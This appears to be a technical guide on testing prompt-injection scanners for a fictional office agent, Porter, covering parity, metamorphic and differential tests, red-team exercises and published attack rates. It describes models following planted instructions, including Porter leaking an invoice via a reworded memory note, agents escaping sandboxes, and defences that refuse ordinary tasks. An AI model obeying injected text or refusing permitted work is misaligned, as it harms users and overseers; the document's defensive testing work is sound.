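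Porter's developers write test texts for each rule, because a single nonsense phrase that every scanner flags would show that a scanner runs on a channel, but not that it has the right rules. The texts for the rule about financial records ask Porter to send those records to an address ending in ".invalid", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. The texts for the rule about passwords contain a made-up password that opens nothing. Every text also includes a random code, so the test can recognise it wherever it turns up.

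Each rule gets five test wordings, because text patterns often miss a rewording. For financial records, these include one about account statements and one about payslips. Each wording should match only one rule. If it matches two, a channel could lack one of those rules and still flag the text, so the test would miss the gap.

The test then delivers each text the way it would arrive in ordinary use. It sends the stand-in for mail to a test mailbox, where Porter finds it with the mail search. It puts the stand-in for the staff handbook into a PDF, which the indexing program splits and stores. To save a note, Porter's model must call the memory tool, so the developers replace the model with a small program, the recorder, which returns a scripted tool call and saves every request meant for the model.

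Everything else in the test is the code that the developers release. Hermes Agent's *Development Guide* similarly asks contributors to test security boundaries on the real path, with a temporary data folder, because "Mocks hide integration bugs". A mock is a simplified replacement for part of a program. The recorder is a mock too, but it comes after the last check, so it can't hide a fault in the checks. It also makes the test safe, because there is no model to follow a stand-in that gets through.

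The core of the test is short:

```
def test_parity(rule, text, channel):
    requests, log = deliver(channel, text)
    assert outcome(requests, log) == POLICY[rule, channel]
```

The test result depends on both the scanner's log and the saved requests. If the policy is to block a text, the log must name the right rule, and the requests must contain the notice but not the random code. If the policy is only to log a match, the log must name the rule and the text must arrive in full.

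A control's log isn't enough to judge a test by, because it can record a block even though the text was delivered, as Singh and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. They tested the controls on a coding agent and judged the results from saved files and from what local test servers had received. Their own detector also missed three leaks until they decoded the data. Porter's test would have the same problem if Porter marked tool results with Base64, so the recorder would have to decode them before looking for the random code.

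A broken channel that delivers nothing would look like one that blocks every harmful message, so the test also sends a harmless message through each channel and checks that it arrives.

### Why calling the scanner directly can mislead

It would be much quicker to skip the mailbox and the PDF and call the scanner's function directly. For voicemail, such a test might be:

```
def test_voicemail_scanner():
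    assert scan("voicemail", STAND_IN).flagged
```

This test would have passed even while voicemail was missing from the SCANNED list. It calls the scanner directly, so it can't detect that the live route fails to call it.

Developers can miss gaps if they test a commercial scanner separately from the application that uses it. For example, an application can run a model on Amazon Bedrock through the InvokeModel operation, with a guardrail that filters prompt attacks. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, this filter doesn't check for prompt attacks unless the developer puts tags around the user's text. But developers can also call a guardrail without running a model, as AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains, and the web console can't check only part of a prompt. The guardrail could therefore flag an attack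 in a direct test but not check for it in the released application, because the tags are missing.

Some checks cover less of an agent than their names suggest. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that agent-level guardrails "don't run everywhere". In a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent, and tool guardrails run only on the tools they are attached to. If Porter were such a chain, a direct test of the input guardrail would pass even though the guardrail never ran on messages to the second agent.

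Direct calls are still useful for finding the cause of a failure. If the scanner flags a text when called directly but the text gets through on the live route, the fault is probably in the route. If the scanner misses the text in both cases, the rule probably needs fixing.

### Running 600 cases

The first version of the test covers six of Porter's fourteen channels (counting voicemail). These are the five whose scanners the reviewers compared, plus the context file. With 20 rules and five wordings of each, the test has 600 cases (20 × 5 × 6), or 100 per channel.

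Under the policy, the scanners should flag 583 of them. Fifteen of the exceptions come from three rules about standing instructions on mail, which Porter allows in the context file. The other two are the wordings about account statements and payslips in skills, which are exceptions because the skill scanner won't have the new list until Friday's release. The developers record this difference with an expiry date of Monday, after which the test will count any remaining misses as failures.

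They run the test on Thursday:

| Channel | Flagged, as declared | Let through, as declared | Undeclared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff handbook | 93 | 0 | 7 missed |
| Summaries | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Skills | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Context file | 85 | 14 | 1 flagged |
| **Total** | **576** | **16** | **8** |

The real problem is in the handbook, but if the developers had counted only flags, the context file would have looked like the worst channel. Fourteen of the context file's 15 unflagged or disputed cases are what the policy asks for. Totals can also hide differences between channels that miss the same number of texts but not the same ones. Singh and Srinivasa found that two controls with identical success counts differed in their refusals of harmless work. So the test also lists every undeclared difference by rule and wording.

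The one in the context file was a mistake in the test. The stand-in text was an instruction to Porter to copy the office manager on invoices without mentioning it to the customer, which also matched a rule about hiding actions from people. The developers wanted that rule to apply, so they rewrote the stand-in.

The seven misses in the handbook took longer to explain. One was the wording about payslips, and each of the other six belonged to a different rule. When the developers called the handbook scanner directly, it flagged all seven, so they looked for a fault in how the text reached the scanner. They tried the same texts in a plain text version of the handbook instead of a PDF, and Porter flagged the six but not the one about payslips. In the PDF, each of the six had a word split across two lines.

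The reviewers had already corrected both of these faults in the handbook scanner, so the developers suspected that Porter was running old code. The indexing program's log confirmed this. The program installs the scanner as a package, and its settings specified last month's version, so it had never used the corrected code that the reviewers had read. After the developers updated the version and reran the handbook cases, Porter flagged all 100.

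They also check the test by breaking Porter on purpose. If they take mail off the SCANNED list, the test should report 100 failures for mail. If it still passes, it isn't testing the live route. Software testers call this mutation testing, and *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, defines a set of such faults.

### A test for channels with no policy

The parity test can't find a gap in a channel that nobody has added to it. Porter's developers need a separate test that fails whenever a channel has no policy entry:

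```
def test_every_channel_has_a_policy():
    for channel in Channel:
        for rule in RULES:
            assert (rule, channel) in POLICY
```

Channel is a list of names. If the developers kept it only for the test, whoever added voicemail could forget it just as they forgot SCANNED. So they change add_input, the function that passes text to the context window, to reject any name that isn't on the list. A developer who adds voicemail then has to put it on the list before the feature will work. The test will fail until somebody decides what each rule should do on that channel, even if the decision is not to run it.

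Some code might add text to the window without calling add_input. To detect this, the developers have add_input log each piece of text it passes on, and a second test compares the log with the complete request captured by the recorder. Any text that is in the request but not in the log bypassed add_input.

A test that Porter has exactly fourteen channels, though easier to write, would fail for every new channel, whether or not the channel had a policy, and people would get used to changing the number. Hermes Agent's guide rules out such tests and recommends testing how two sets of data must relate, for example that every model in a catalogue has an entry for the length of its context window.

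### Differential testing

In the parity test, the developers decided in advance what should happen to every text, which they can't do for thousands of real emails. Differential testing instead gives two scanners the same input and looks for disagreements. If the mail scanner flags an email and the skill scanner doesn't, either one of them is wrong or a declared difference explains it.

Suppose the developers run both scanners on 10,000 archived emails, and the scanners disagree about 31. A person can read those 31 in about an hour. Some will be false alarms by one scanner, and others may be misses by the other.

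*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly compares six language models acting as safety judges. The comparison used about 350 prompts in six languages and needed no correct answers from people. The judges gave contrasting verdicts on the same input, and how much they disagreed depended on the safety criterion.

Differential testing can't find a text that both scanners miss. If one scanner misses 20% of harmful texts and the other 30%, and their misses are independent, both will miss 6% and they will disagree on 38%. But scanners with shared rules tend to miss the same texts. If the second scanner misses everything the first one does and more, both will miss 20% and they will disagree on only 10%. So as Porter's scanners become more consistent, differential testing finds fewer misses, even when important ones remain.

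### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing needs only one scanner. The tester changes a text in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict and checks whether the verdict stays the same. If *T* is the change, the expected relation for channel *c* is

*V*<sub>c</sub>(*T*(*t*)) = *V*<sub>c</sub>(*t*).

Sometimes the verdict should change in a predictable way instead. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives an example from language processing: if the tester swaps two things in a one-way relation, the answer should swap as well. Porter's developers use both kinds:

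| Change | Expected verdict | Fault that it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Move a paragraph from the start of a long document to the end | Same | A scanner that checks only part of the text |
| Save a plain text page as a PDF | Same | Missing normalisation |
| Add two pages of ordinary text before a paragraph | Same | Segments that divide a sentence |
| Move a permitted mail instruction from the context file to an email | Changes from allowed to flagged | A declared difference that the program applies too widely |

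The last change is to the channel rather than the text. A parity test is in effect a metamorphic test that makes this change, and the policy defines the expected relation between the outputs.

The method has also found many errors in content moderation, which depends on scanners too. In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied 2,000 messages from real users and derived eleven relations, each a way to alter harmful text without changing its meaning. They then tested commercial moderation software from Google, Baidu and Huawei. The highest error rates on the altered texts were 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei, though the products have probably changed a lot since 2023. Retraining a model on the altered texts lowered its error rate to between 0% and 5.9% without reducing its accuracy on the original test set.

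A failed relation is evidence of an error only if the change to the input preserved its meaning. Wang, Huang and colleagues cite a study in which 44% of the test cases from leading generators were false alarms, because the altered text had a different meaning or bad grammar. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) also found that some false alarms are unavoidable. But metamorphic testing identified 11% of failures that traditional testing had missed, without needing labelled data.

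The tester still has to work out which of the two verdicts is wrong. If the check uses text patterns, they can then find the faulty line. A language model's failure is harder to diagnose. *From Untestable to Testable* describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three models, with mixed results, and explains that the cause of a failure may lie in the model's parameters, where a developer can't simply correct it. Porter's developers could still change the judge's question or add a pattern for the text the judge missed.

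### Testing for false alarms

The stand-ins can't reveal false alarms, so the developers also need to send ordinary documents through the same entry points, using each channel's release thresholds. These documents should come from the channel being tested because a detector's results depend on the data, as the title of *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) indicates. The developers can use archived email to test the mail channel and packages that staff have already installed to test the skills channel.

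The set has to be large enough to reveal small changes in a low false-alarm rate. Porter's tool-result scanner flags 0.5% of harmless results. If a change doubled that rate to 1%, a test with 100 documents would have a 37% chance of raising no false alarms. With 10,000 documents, the expected number would rise from 50 to 100, which would be easy to notice. Porter takes in that many tool results in a day, so they could supply the test set, although someone should check the flagged ones for real attacks before calling them harmless.

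The developers also add security newsletters and staff training materials about phishing. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that classifiers raise many false alarms on legitimate questions about attacks. Security newsletters and training materials are rare in Porter's mail, so the developers report the false-alarm rate for them separately. Otherwise, a few dozen newsletters could make the scanner's overall false-alarm rate look much higher than it is in practice.

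When staff report a false alarm, the developers fix it and add the document to the set. Hermes's developers similarly added a test for "praxis".

### What a clean result supports

After the repairs, all six channels match the policy on all 600 cases. It is unclear how much we can infer from this about the attacks a scanner would miss.

If a scanner misses a share *p* of attacks, it will catch *n* independent, randomly drawn attacks with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

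*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 / *n*.

For 100 attacks with no misses, the bound is 2.95%. If the scanner misses one of the 100, the bound rises to about 4.7%. To lower the bound to 1%, the developers would need 299 attacks with no misses.

Porter's 100 cases on each channel don't meet the conditions for this calculation. The developers wrote them by hand while looking at the rules, so they probably thought of wordings much like the ones the rules already cover. The cases aren't independent either. If a channel lacks a rule, it will usually miss all five wordings that test it. If the five always passed or failed together, the 100 cases would amount to only 20, and the bound would be about 14%. Even that bound would hold only if the 20 rules were a random sample of the kinds of attack Porter faces.

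Running the same 100 texts again doesn't lower the bound on the failure rate. Thirty clean runs would give 3,000 passes per channel, but a bound of 0.1% would be wrong because all the passes would come from those 100 texts. Singh and Srinivasa make the same point about their own study, in which repeated runs shared tasks that the researchers had written.

The developers could make the bound valid for a narrower question. They could collect 5,000 reported attacks that Porter's rules should cover, draw 100 at random and convert them into harmless stand-ins. If the mail scanner flagged all 100, they could claim with 95% confidence that it would miss no more than about 3% of the stand-ins if they converted the whole collection. They still couldn't apply the figure to next month's attacks, especially those from attackers who adapt their wording to the scanner.

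The 600 hand-written cases are better evidence about partial fixes. A channel with no check will fail every case that should be flagged under the policy, so one such text is enough to find the gap. A missing word-list entry can be found only with a text that uses that entry, which is why the developers added one for payslips. A run with no failures shows that the rules work for these 100 texts on all six channels in the version they tested.

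### Scanners whose verdicts vary

A text pattern always gives the same verdict on the same text. A classifier usually does too, but small numerical differences can change its verdict when the score is close to the threshold. The developers therefore test the score as well as the verdict. Some commercial scanners make this easy. For example, AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes checks that return only a score and let the developer decide how to respond.

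If Porter's threshold is 0.8, its test might require every stand-in to score at least 0.85. The paragraph about account statements scores 0.86 and passes. If a new version of the classifier scored it 0.81, Porter would still flag it, but the test would fail, which would warn the developers that the margin had shrunk.

Judges vary much more. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two small models changed their verdicts when asked the same question again. At a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token, GPT-4o-mini flipped 13.3% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 13.9%. At a temperature of 0, which should remove the randomness, the rates were 2.8% and 7.9%, and one question still had a flip rate of 50%. The paper suggests the remaining variation comes from rounding and from how the provider groups requests, which Porter's developers couldn't control.

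*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models of 7 to 12 billion parameters would refuse harmful requests, and found that a single run agreed with the result of many runs 92.5% of the time. Both studies used models that are now old or small, and neither tested a scanner, but any judge whose answers vary will cause the same problem in a test.

A parity test on such a judge can report differences that don't exist. If mail and memory use the same judge and it flags a text 90% of the time, the two channels will disagree in 18% of single runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to flaky tests in ordinary software, which can pass in one run and fail in the next though the program hasn't changed. *AgentAssay* cites research in which 2–16% of test failures in large projects were flaky. Developers who see many such failures tend to rerun the test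 until it passes, and may do the same when the fault is real.

The developers can instead run each case several times and require a minimum number of flags. Suppose Porter gets a judge for the three rules about mail, which the policy applies on five of the six channels. That makes 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 cases. The test runs each case 20 times and passes it if the judge flags it at least 18 times. A case that the judge flags 98% of the time has a 99.3% chance of passing, while one that it flags 70% of the time has a 3.5% chance.

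With 75 cases, though, even good texts will occasionally cause a failure. If the judge flags each text 98% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is about 41%. So the developers run any failing case another 20 times and report it only if it fails again. This cuts the chance of a false report to about 0.4% for the whole test. It also lets a few more weak texts through, since a text that the judge flags 70% of the time now passes about 7% of the time.

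Testers can save runs by stopping at a case's third miss, because the case can no longer pass. For a text that the judge flags 70% of the time, the third miss comes after about ten runs on average. *AgentAssay* uses sequential analysis, a more formal version of this idea, to decide after each run whether the evidence is strong enough to stop.

Some rare failures will still go undetected. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) repeated each test 30 times, similar to practice at the software company SAP, as a compromise between finding every flaky test and avoiding false flags caused by noise in the test environment. Thirty runs have a 99% chance of revealing a miss that happens 14% of the time, but only a 26% chance if it happens 1% of the time.

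Porter could also reduce the variation by asking the judge three times and taking the majority answer. The judge would then flag 97% of the time a text that it now flags 90% of the time, using three times the computation. But voting lowers the rate for a text that the judge wrongly passes more than half the time. Developers should therefore check the rate for each wording before they turn voting on, and rewrite the judge's question if some wordings are flagged less than half the time.

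## Red-teaming the agent and judging how much its scanners protect

Porter's parity tests replace the model with a recorder, so they show which texts get past the scanners but not what Porter would do with them. Red-teaming tests the whole agent. People, or models they direct, act as attackers and look for any way to make the agent cause a particular harm, choosing the channel and wording as they go.

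A red team can also follow text as it changes inside the agent. Porter's model rewords an email when it saves a note about it, so the memory scanner receives wording that the parity tests didn't cover. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, McKerchar ranks injections by how far they can spread. The mildest disappear when the session ends. Those saved to memory load again in every later session, and those passed to other agents may reach systems the developer doesn't control. Each time the text moves into memory or to another agent, a scanner has another chance to catch it, and a red team can test whether it does.

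### Setting up the exercise

The developers first decide which channels the red team may use and which harms count. Porter has fourteen channels, and the developers care about three harms: lost money, leaked mail and deleted files. That makes 42 combinations, or 39 without the system prompt, which no outsider can write to. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) uses a similar plan to benchmark an open-source agent. It combines seven places to plant text, twelve styles of attack and five harmful goals, then keeps the 169 feasible combinations out of 420.

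The exercise needs an environment where a successful attack does no damage. Zhao and colleagues used a virtual machine with a real cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited balance, and with working email and chat accounts that they controlled, which let them check whether a message had actually been sent. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran each attack in a fresh container with restricted network access. Porter's developers install a copy on a separate machine, fill it with invented staff and invoices, and let it reach only test servers. They keep real passwords off the machine because McKerchar reports several cases of agents escaping from sandboxes.

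The red team also needs to specify who the attacker is and what they can do. At Porter's firm, one member plays a stranger who can send email, another a supplier the firm already writes to, and a third an employee who can edit the staff handbook. The developers let all three read the scanners' code, since a patient attacker could work out many of the rules by trial and error. Attackers who can adapt to a defence usually get past it, according to research that McKerchar cites, so a test with fixed attacks tends to overstate the protection.

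The developers define a successful attack before the first attempt, because otherwise people will argue about every result. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the planted text affected what the agent did and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The first condition excludes ordinary mistakes, such as Porter sending an invoice to the wrong person when the planted text had no effect on it. Nguyen and colleagues added that an agent that only notices or quotes the planted text has not been compromised.

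A model can judge the transcripts, but the developers should check its judgments against evidence of what the agent did, such as the test server's outgoing mail. Nguyen and colleagues compared model judges with people on 219 items. A panel of three models scored 0.92 for agreement with the people, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The single model that judged the main results scored 0.53 and tended to miss successful attacks. For GPT-5.4, it counted 12.6% of attacks as successful, while a search for evidence such as stolen files or altered passwords gave 19.6%.

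The record needs a separate column for unfinished runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack rate in the same benchmark (3.2%), but only because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

### Recording results and testing the fix

Porter's red team records how far each attempt got as well as whether it succeeded. For leaked mail, four of the paths gave these results:

| Path | Attempts | Reached the model | Porter began the harmful action | Mail leaked |
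|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, opened in the same session | 60 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Voicemail, opened in the same session | 60 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| Staff handbook | 40 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Email, saved as a note, loaded in a later session | 40 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

Many attempts reached the model because Porter's policy is to log standing instructions about mail in incoming text, not block them. The approval step for new addresses then stopped all eight actions in the first three rows and three of the five in the last.

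The two leaks came from the person playing the supplier. Porter read the supplier's email, and the model saved the instruction in it as a note in its own words. The memory scanner flags the original wording but missed the reworded version, so Porter never asked anyone to approve the note. Two weeks later by the test machine's clock, Porter loaded the note and sent another firm's invoice to the supplier, whose address it already had. Porter had marked the note as untrusted data, but the model followed it anyway. No parity test would have found this path, because both scanners gave the right verdict on the same text.

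The developers could add the new wording to the memory scanner, but the model might use different words next time. They decide Porter should ask a person before saving any note while an outsider's text is in the context window. Porter saves about 20 notes a day, so this adds at most about 20 short questions a day.

To retest, the red team first repeats the successful attack on the old version to learn how often it works. If it works only 5% of the time, 20 clean runs on the new version are weak evidence of a fix, because the old version would have a 36% chance of the same result (0.95<sup>20</sup>). Lowering that chance below 5% takes 59 clean runs. The red team then spends two more days looking for a way around the fix, and the developers add a harmless version of the reworded note to the parity tests.

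The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how thorough a red team was. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model, and researchers then retrained the model on each tool's successes. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. But against attacks it had not been trained on, the model retrained on the larger set failed on up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the smaller set. The researchers had picked those tasks because they were easy to attack, and the pattern held in three of their four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few ideas. Porter's red team therefore records the idea behind each attempt and counts ideas separately from attempts.

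### Injection rates by channel

Published figures show how much the channel can matter. Zhao and colleagues ran their 169 cases once with each of five models:

| Where the text was planted | Cases per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% | 2–20% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 34% | 0–50% |
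| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 50–100% |
| Public tutorial posts | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0–20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 27.2% | 10.7–29.6% |

The researchers trace the group-chat result partly to labelling. The program they tested gave messages from anyone in the group the same label as the user's own messages, but labelled emails and files as tool results. The channels aren't fully comparable, though, because the attacks also differed in style. Those in the group chat were plain requests addressed to the agent, while those in emails and documents used ten kinds of disguise.

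The overall attack success rate also depends heavily on how many cases each channel contributes. Of the 18 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats, where every attack succeeded. With 50 group-chat cases instead of 15, and the same success rate in each channel, the overall rate would have been about 26% instead of 10.7%.

Attack success rates can also differ by format within a channel. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 455 runs for each combination of channel and format. Attacks in skills succeeded in 14.3% of runs when they arrived as text and 16.0% when they arrived as files. In another channel, none of the attacks succeeded as text, but 25.5% succeeded as files. An inventory that listed only the channel would not show that difference, so Porter's developers test PDF attachments and the text of emails separately.

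*Bad Memory* (2026) tested text that an agent stores and loads again by planting instructions in memory files. It measured three kinds of harm, with ten trials for each model and harm. Credential theft succeeded more often on the weaker models, GPT-5.2 and Haiku, than on GPT-5.5 and Opus. But when the planted text promoted a particular payment card, GPT-5.5 recommended that card in all ten trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence), which would still be high.

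The program around the model also affects attack success rates. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks, running 26,220 attacks with no defences in place, and labelled each piece of text with one of 12 channel types. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. When they repeated 456 successful attacks in two other agent programs with the same models, only 102 worked. Some would probably have failed if repeated in the original program too, so the drop overstates the effect of changing programs. Even so, a developer can't assume that a rate measured in someone else's agent holds for their own.

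### What system cards report

Developers describe a model's tests and safeguards in its system card. VentureBeat compared cards from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four surfaces (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing), OpenAI for one and Google for none. A surface here is broader than a channel, since a browsing agent can take in text from web pages, search results and downloaded files.

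Results for Claude Opus 4.6 show why the split is useful. According to VentureBeat, no attack worked in a restricted coding environment in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of working, an attacker would be 99% likely to succeed within 25 attempts. The actual success rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that attacks succeed early in some scenarios but keep failing in others.

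Several of the published figures compare the same model with and without safeguards, meaning extra protections around the model. The first row comes from Anthropic, the next three from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of the company's April 2026 card, and the last from VentureBeat:

| Model and surface | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 8.0% | 1.4% |
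| Claude Opus 4.6, browser | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, browser | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, browser | 0.68% | 0.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The rows come from different tests, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Safeguards cut successful attacks on Opus 4.6 by about 91% in the browser but only 27% in computer use. The gap could be because the computer-use test allowed so many attempts, or because the safeguards suit web pages better. A developer who knew only the browser figure would greatly overestimate the protection in computer use.

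Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample of the attacks it will face, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says its evaluations include safeguards unless otherwise noted, so developers who run the model without them shouldn't count on the same result.

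The choice of model still makes a large difference. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the security company Gray Swan in which the share of scenarios compromised within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. These figures can help Porter's developers choose a model, but they can't show which scanner is weak because they combine all channels.

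### Defences that work by ignoring context

An agent can also have a low attack rate because it ignores most of what it reads. If Porter disregarded all instructions in documents, no planted instruction would work. It could still find an invoice's due date, but it couldn't work through the onboarding checklist when Marta asked it to.

In their February 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress contextual input. None of the five benchmarks they reviewed included tasks in which the agent had to decide what to do based on something it read while working. A defence could therefore block such input without lowering its usefulness score.

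The researchers built a benchmark called AgentPI to measure what other benchmarks left out. It has five kinds of task, including filling in a value from a file, choosing between two actions based on what a tool returns, and following instructions in a document the user has named. They tested eight defences on it. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, was the best at stopping attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool. But with Progent running, the agent completed fewer than 30% of tasks when it wasn't under attack. It also took only 79% of the normal time, which the researchers attribute to early refusals.

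Progent and another strong defence, Melon, did little against attacks that corrupted a value or condition the agent relied on, because the resulting tool calls looked legitimate. All these tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the exact losses may not apply to current agents. But the flaw in the older benchmarks doesn't depend on the model.

Other researchers have since built tests that avoid it. *ARGUS* (2026) introduces AgentLure, with ten context-dependent tasks in each of four settings: banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The users' requests are deliberately incomplete, so the agent has to read the surrounding material before it can act.

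Scanners can also suppress context the agent needs. Help Net Security reports that PromptGuard, a detection tool, blocked one kind of attack very well when it discarded every document it flagged, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks under that attack. Porter's red team therefore runs harmless tasks, including the onboarding checklist, alongside its attacks and reports how many Porter finishes with the scanners on and off.

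### Why the weakest channel matters most

Suppose an agent has six channels. The scanners on five of them miss 5% of attacks, and the sixth misses 60%. The average miss rate is

(5 × 5% + 60%) / 6 ≈ 14%.

That figure would be relevant only if attackers picked channels at random. An attacker who can choose and knows which scanner is weak faces a miss rate of 60%. One who doesn't know can try each channel once. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one gets past its scanner is

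1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 69%.

The average is also a bad guide to what to fix. If the developers cut the five good scanners' miss rate from 5% to 1%, the average falls to about 11%, but the informed attacker still has a 60% chance of success and the attacker who tries every channel has a 62% chance. If they instead cut the weak scanner's miss rate to 5%, the informed attacker's chance falls to 5% and the chance for the attacker who tries every channel falls to about 26%. Copying an existing rule to the sixth channel is also usually less work than improving five scanners that are already good.

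An attacker who tries every channel will almost certainly trigger at least one alarm, but one who attacks only the weak channel has a 60% chance of triggering none.

These figures describe text that gets past a scanner, but the model may still ignore that text. If the scanner on channel *c* misses a share *m*<sub>c</sub> of attacks, and the model carries out a share *h*<sub>c</sub> of the attacks it receives, an attack succeeds with probability *m*<sub>c</sub>*h*<sub>c</sub>. If *h* is 10% on every channel, an attack has a 6% chance of success on the weak channel and 0.5% on each of the others.

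But *h* varies between channels, as the group-chat results suggest. Suppose Porter's model follows 60% of harmful instructions in the context file and 2% of those on web pages. A context-file scanner that misses 5% then leaves a 3% risk, while a web-page scanner that misses 60% leaves 1.2%. The channel whose scanner has the highest miss rate isn't necessarily the weakest, and parity tests alone can't identify the weakest channel. Red-team results can identify it if the team records how many attempts reached the model and how many of those the model followed.

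An attack that arrives by mail and passes through memory has to get past two scanners. If the mail scanner misses 5% of attacks and the memory scanner misses 60%, only 3% would get past both, provided the misses are independent. But if the memory scanner has only some of the mail scanner's rules, it won't catch anything the mail scanner missed unless the model rewords the text between the two scans.

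### The case for permissions, isolation and separation

Some security engineers would put less effort into scanners. McKerchar argues that developers should assume an attacker will get control of the model and concentrate on limiting what it can then do. The Frontier Model Forum also advises against relying on detection alone, and Nous Research's policy treats scanners as heuristics. A network rule that blocks an address works no matter how the attacker words the text. Such limits also cover channels that nobody has listed, so a limit on outgoing mail would have protected Porter from attacks through voicemail before anyone noticed that voicemail had no scanner.

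Permissions limit which tools an agent can use and what it can do with them. In one version that McKerchar describes, the agent chooses a tool and fills in a few values, and a separate process holds the password and makes the request in a fixed form. The agent can't change the destination, but it also can't use a service unless someone has written a tool for it.

A related proposal, described by the Frontier Model Forum, would allow an agent only two of three abilities that are dangerous together: reading private data, reading untrusted text and communicating externally. Porter has all three, and losing any of them would make it less useful. For example, if it could read email only from approved senders, it would miss the first invoice from every new supplier.

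Isolating the agent, for example in a container, limits the damage from a harmful command, but as McKerchar acknowledges, it does not limit misuse of the tools the agent needs. A container would not have stopped either leak that Porter's red team found.

Separation keeps untrusted text away from decisions. When Marta asks for an invoice's due date, one part of the program plans the steps from her request alone: find the invoice, read the date and write the calendar entry. Another part reads the invoice and returns only a date. An instruction in the invoice can't add a step, because the planning part never receives the invoice. CaMeL, a design the Frontier Model Forum describes, converts the user's request into a restricted form of code. An interpreter runs the code, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a policy. The policy could block an email to an address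 that came from an invoice, however convincing the invoice was.

How much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the design and the task. Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that combined a pattern scanner with rules for each tool call. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it cut successful attacks from 27.2% to zero. Across 123 harmless tasks, it interfered with very few tool calls, sending 8 of 899 to a person and blocking one. But the researchers had written seven of the rules for the resources that their attacks targeted, and they warn that more rules would mean more interruptions. Progent's result on AgentPI shows how much usefulness an agent can lose when the restrictions don't suit its tasks.

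Checks that call another model can also be slow. Task Shield, for example, has a model check whether each action serves the user's request. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent using it took about three times as long as the undefended agent.

Wang and colleagues object that separation also rules out tasks like the onboarding checklist, because the planner isn't allowed to read the steps. McKerchar considers CaMeL promising but found that no mainstream agent program had adopted it or a similar design.

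### What scanners add to the other controls

An agent can cause harm without taking a forbidden action. When GPT-5.5 recommended the attacker's payment card, it only wrote a sentence, so limits on tools or network addresses would not have stopped it. A scanner could have caught the planted text when the agent saved or loaded it. The same applies to an agent that gives a customer false advice or leaves a bad review out of a summary.

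Scanners can also remove a planted note from memory before it leads to an action. A permission check stops one action but leaves the note in place, so the note may prompt another attempt in the next session. Removing the note also prevents the repeated questions to a person that these attempts may produce.

How much a scanner helps depends on whether it suits the channel. Nguyen and colleagues selected attacks and tasks on which their agents were especially vulnerable, and the attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time. Adding Llama Guard or Qwen Guard, which check conversations for harmful content, lowered that rate only to about 44%. Labelling each piece of text with its source lowered it to about 26%, and a written warning in the prompt lowered it to 14.3%. The warning needs no extra model, so it is an obvious thing to try, although it reduced Gemma-3-12B's task completion rate by 16.9 percentage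 points. Scanners built to detect injection might have done better than these two.

In the earlier figures, an attack on the weak channel had a 6% chance of success. A permission rule that stops nine out of ten harmful actions reduces that to 0.6%, and aligning the scanner instead reduces it to 0.5%. With both, the chance is 0.05%, provided the rule is equally good at stopping the attacks that the scanner misses. That may not hold, since the rule about new addresses stopped most of the leaks Porter's red team attempted but none that used a known address.

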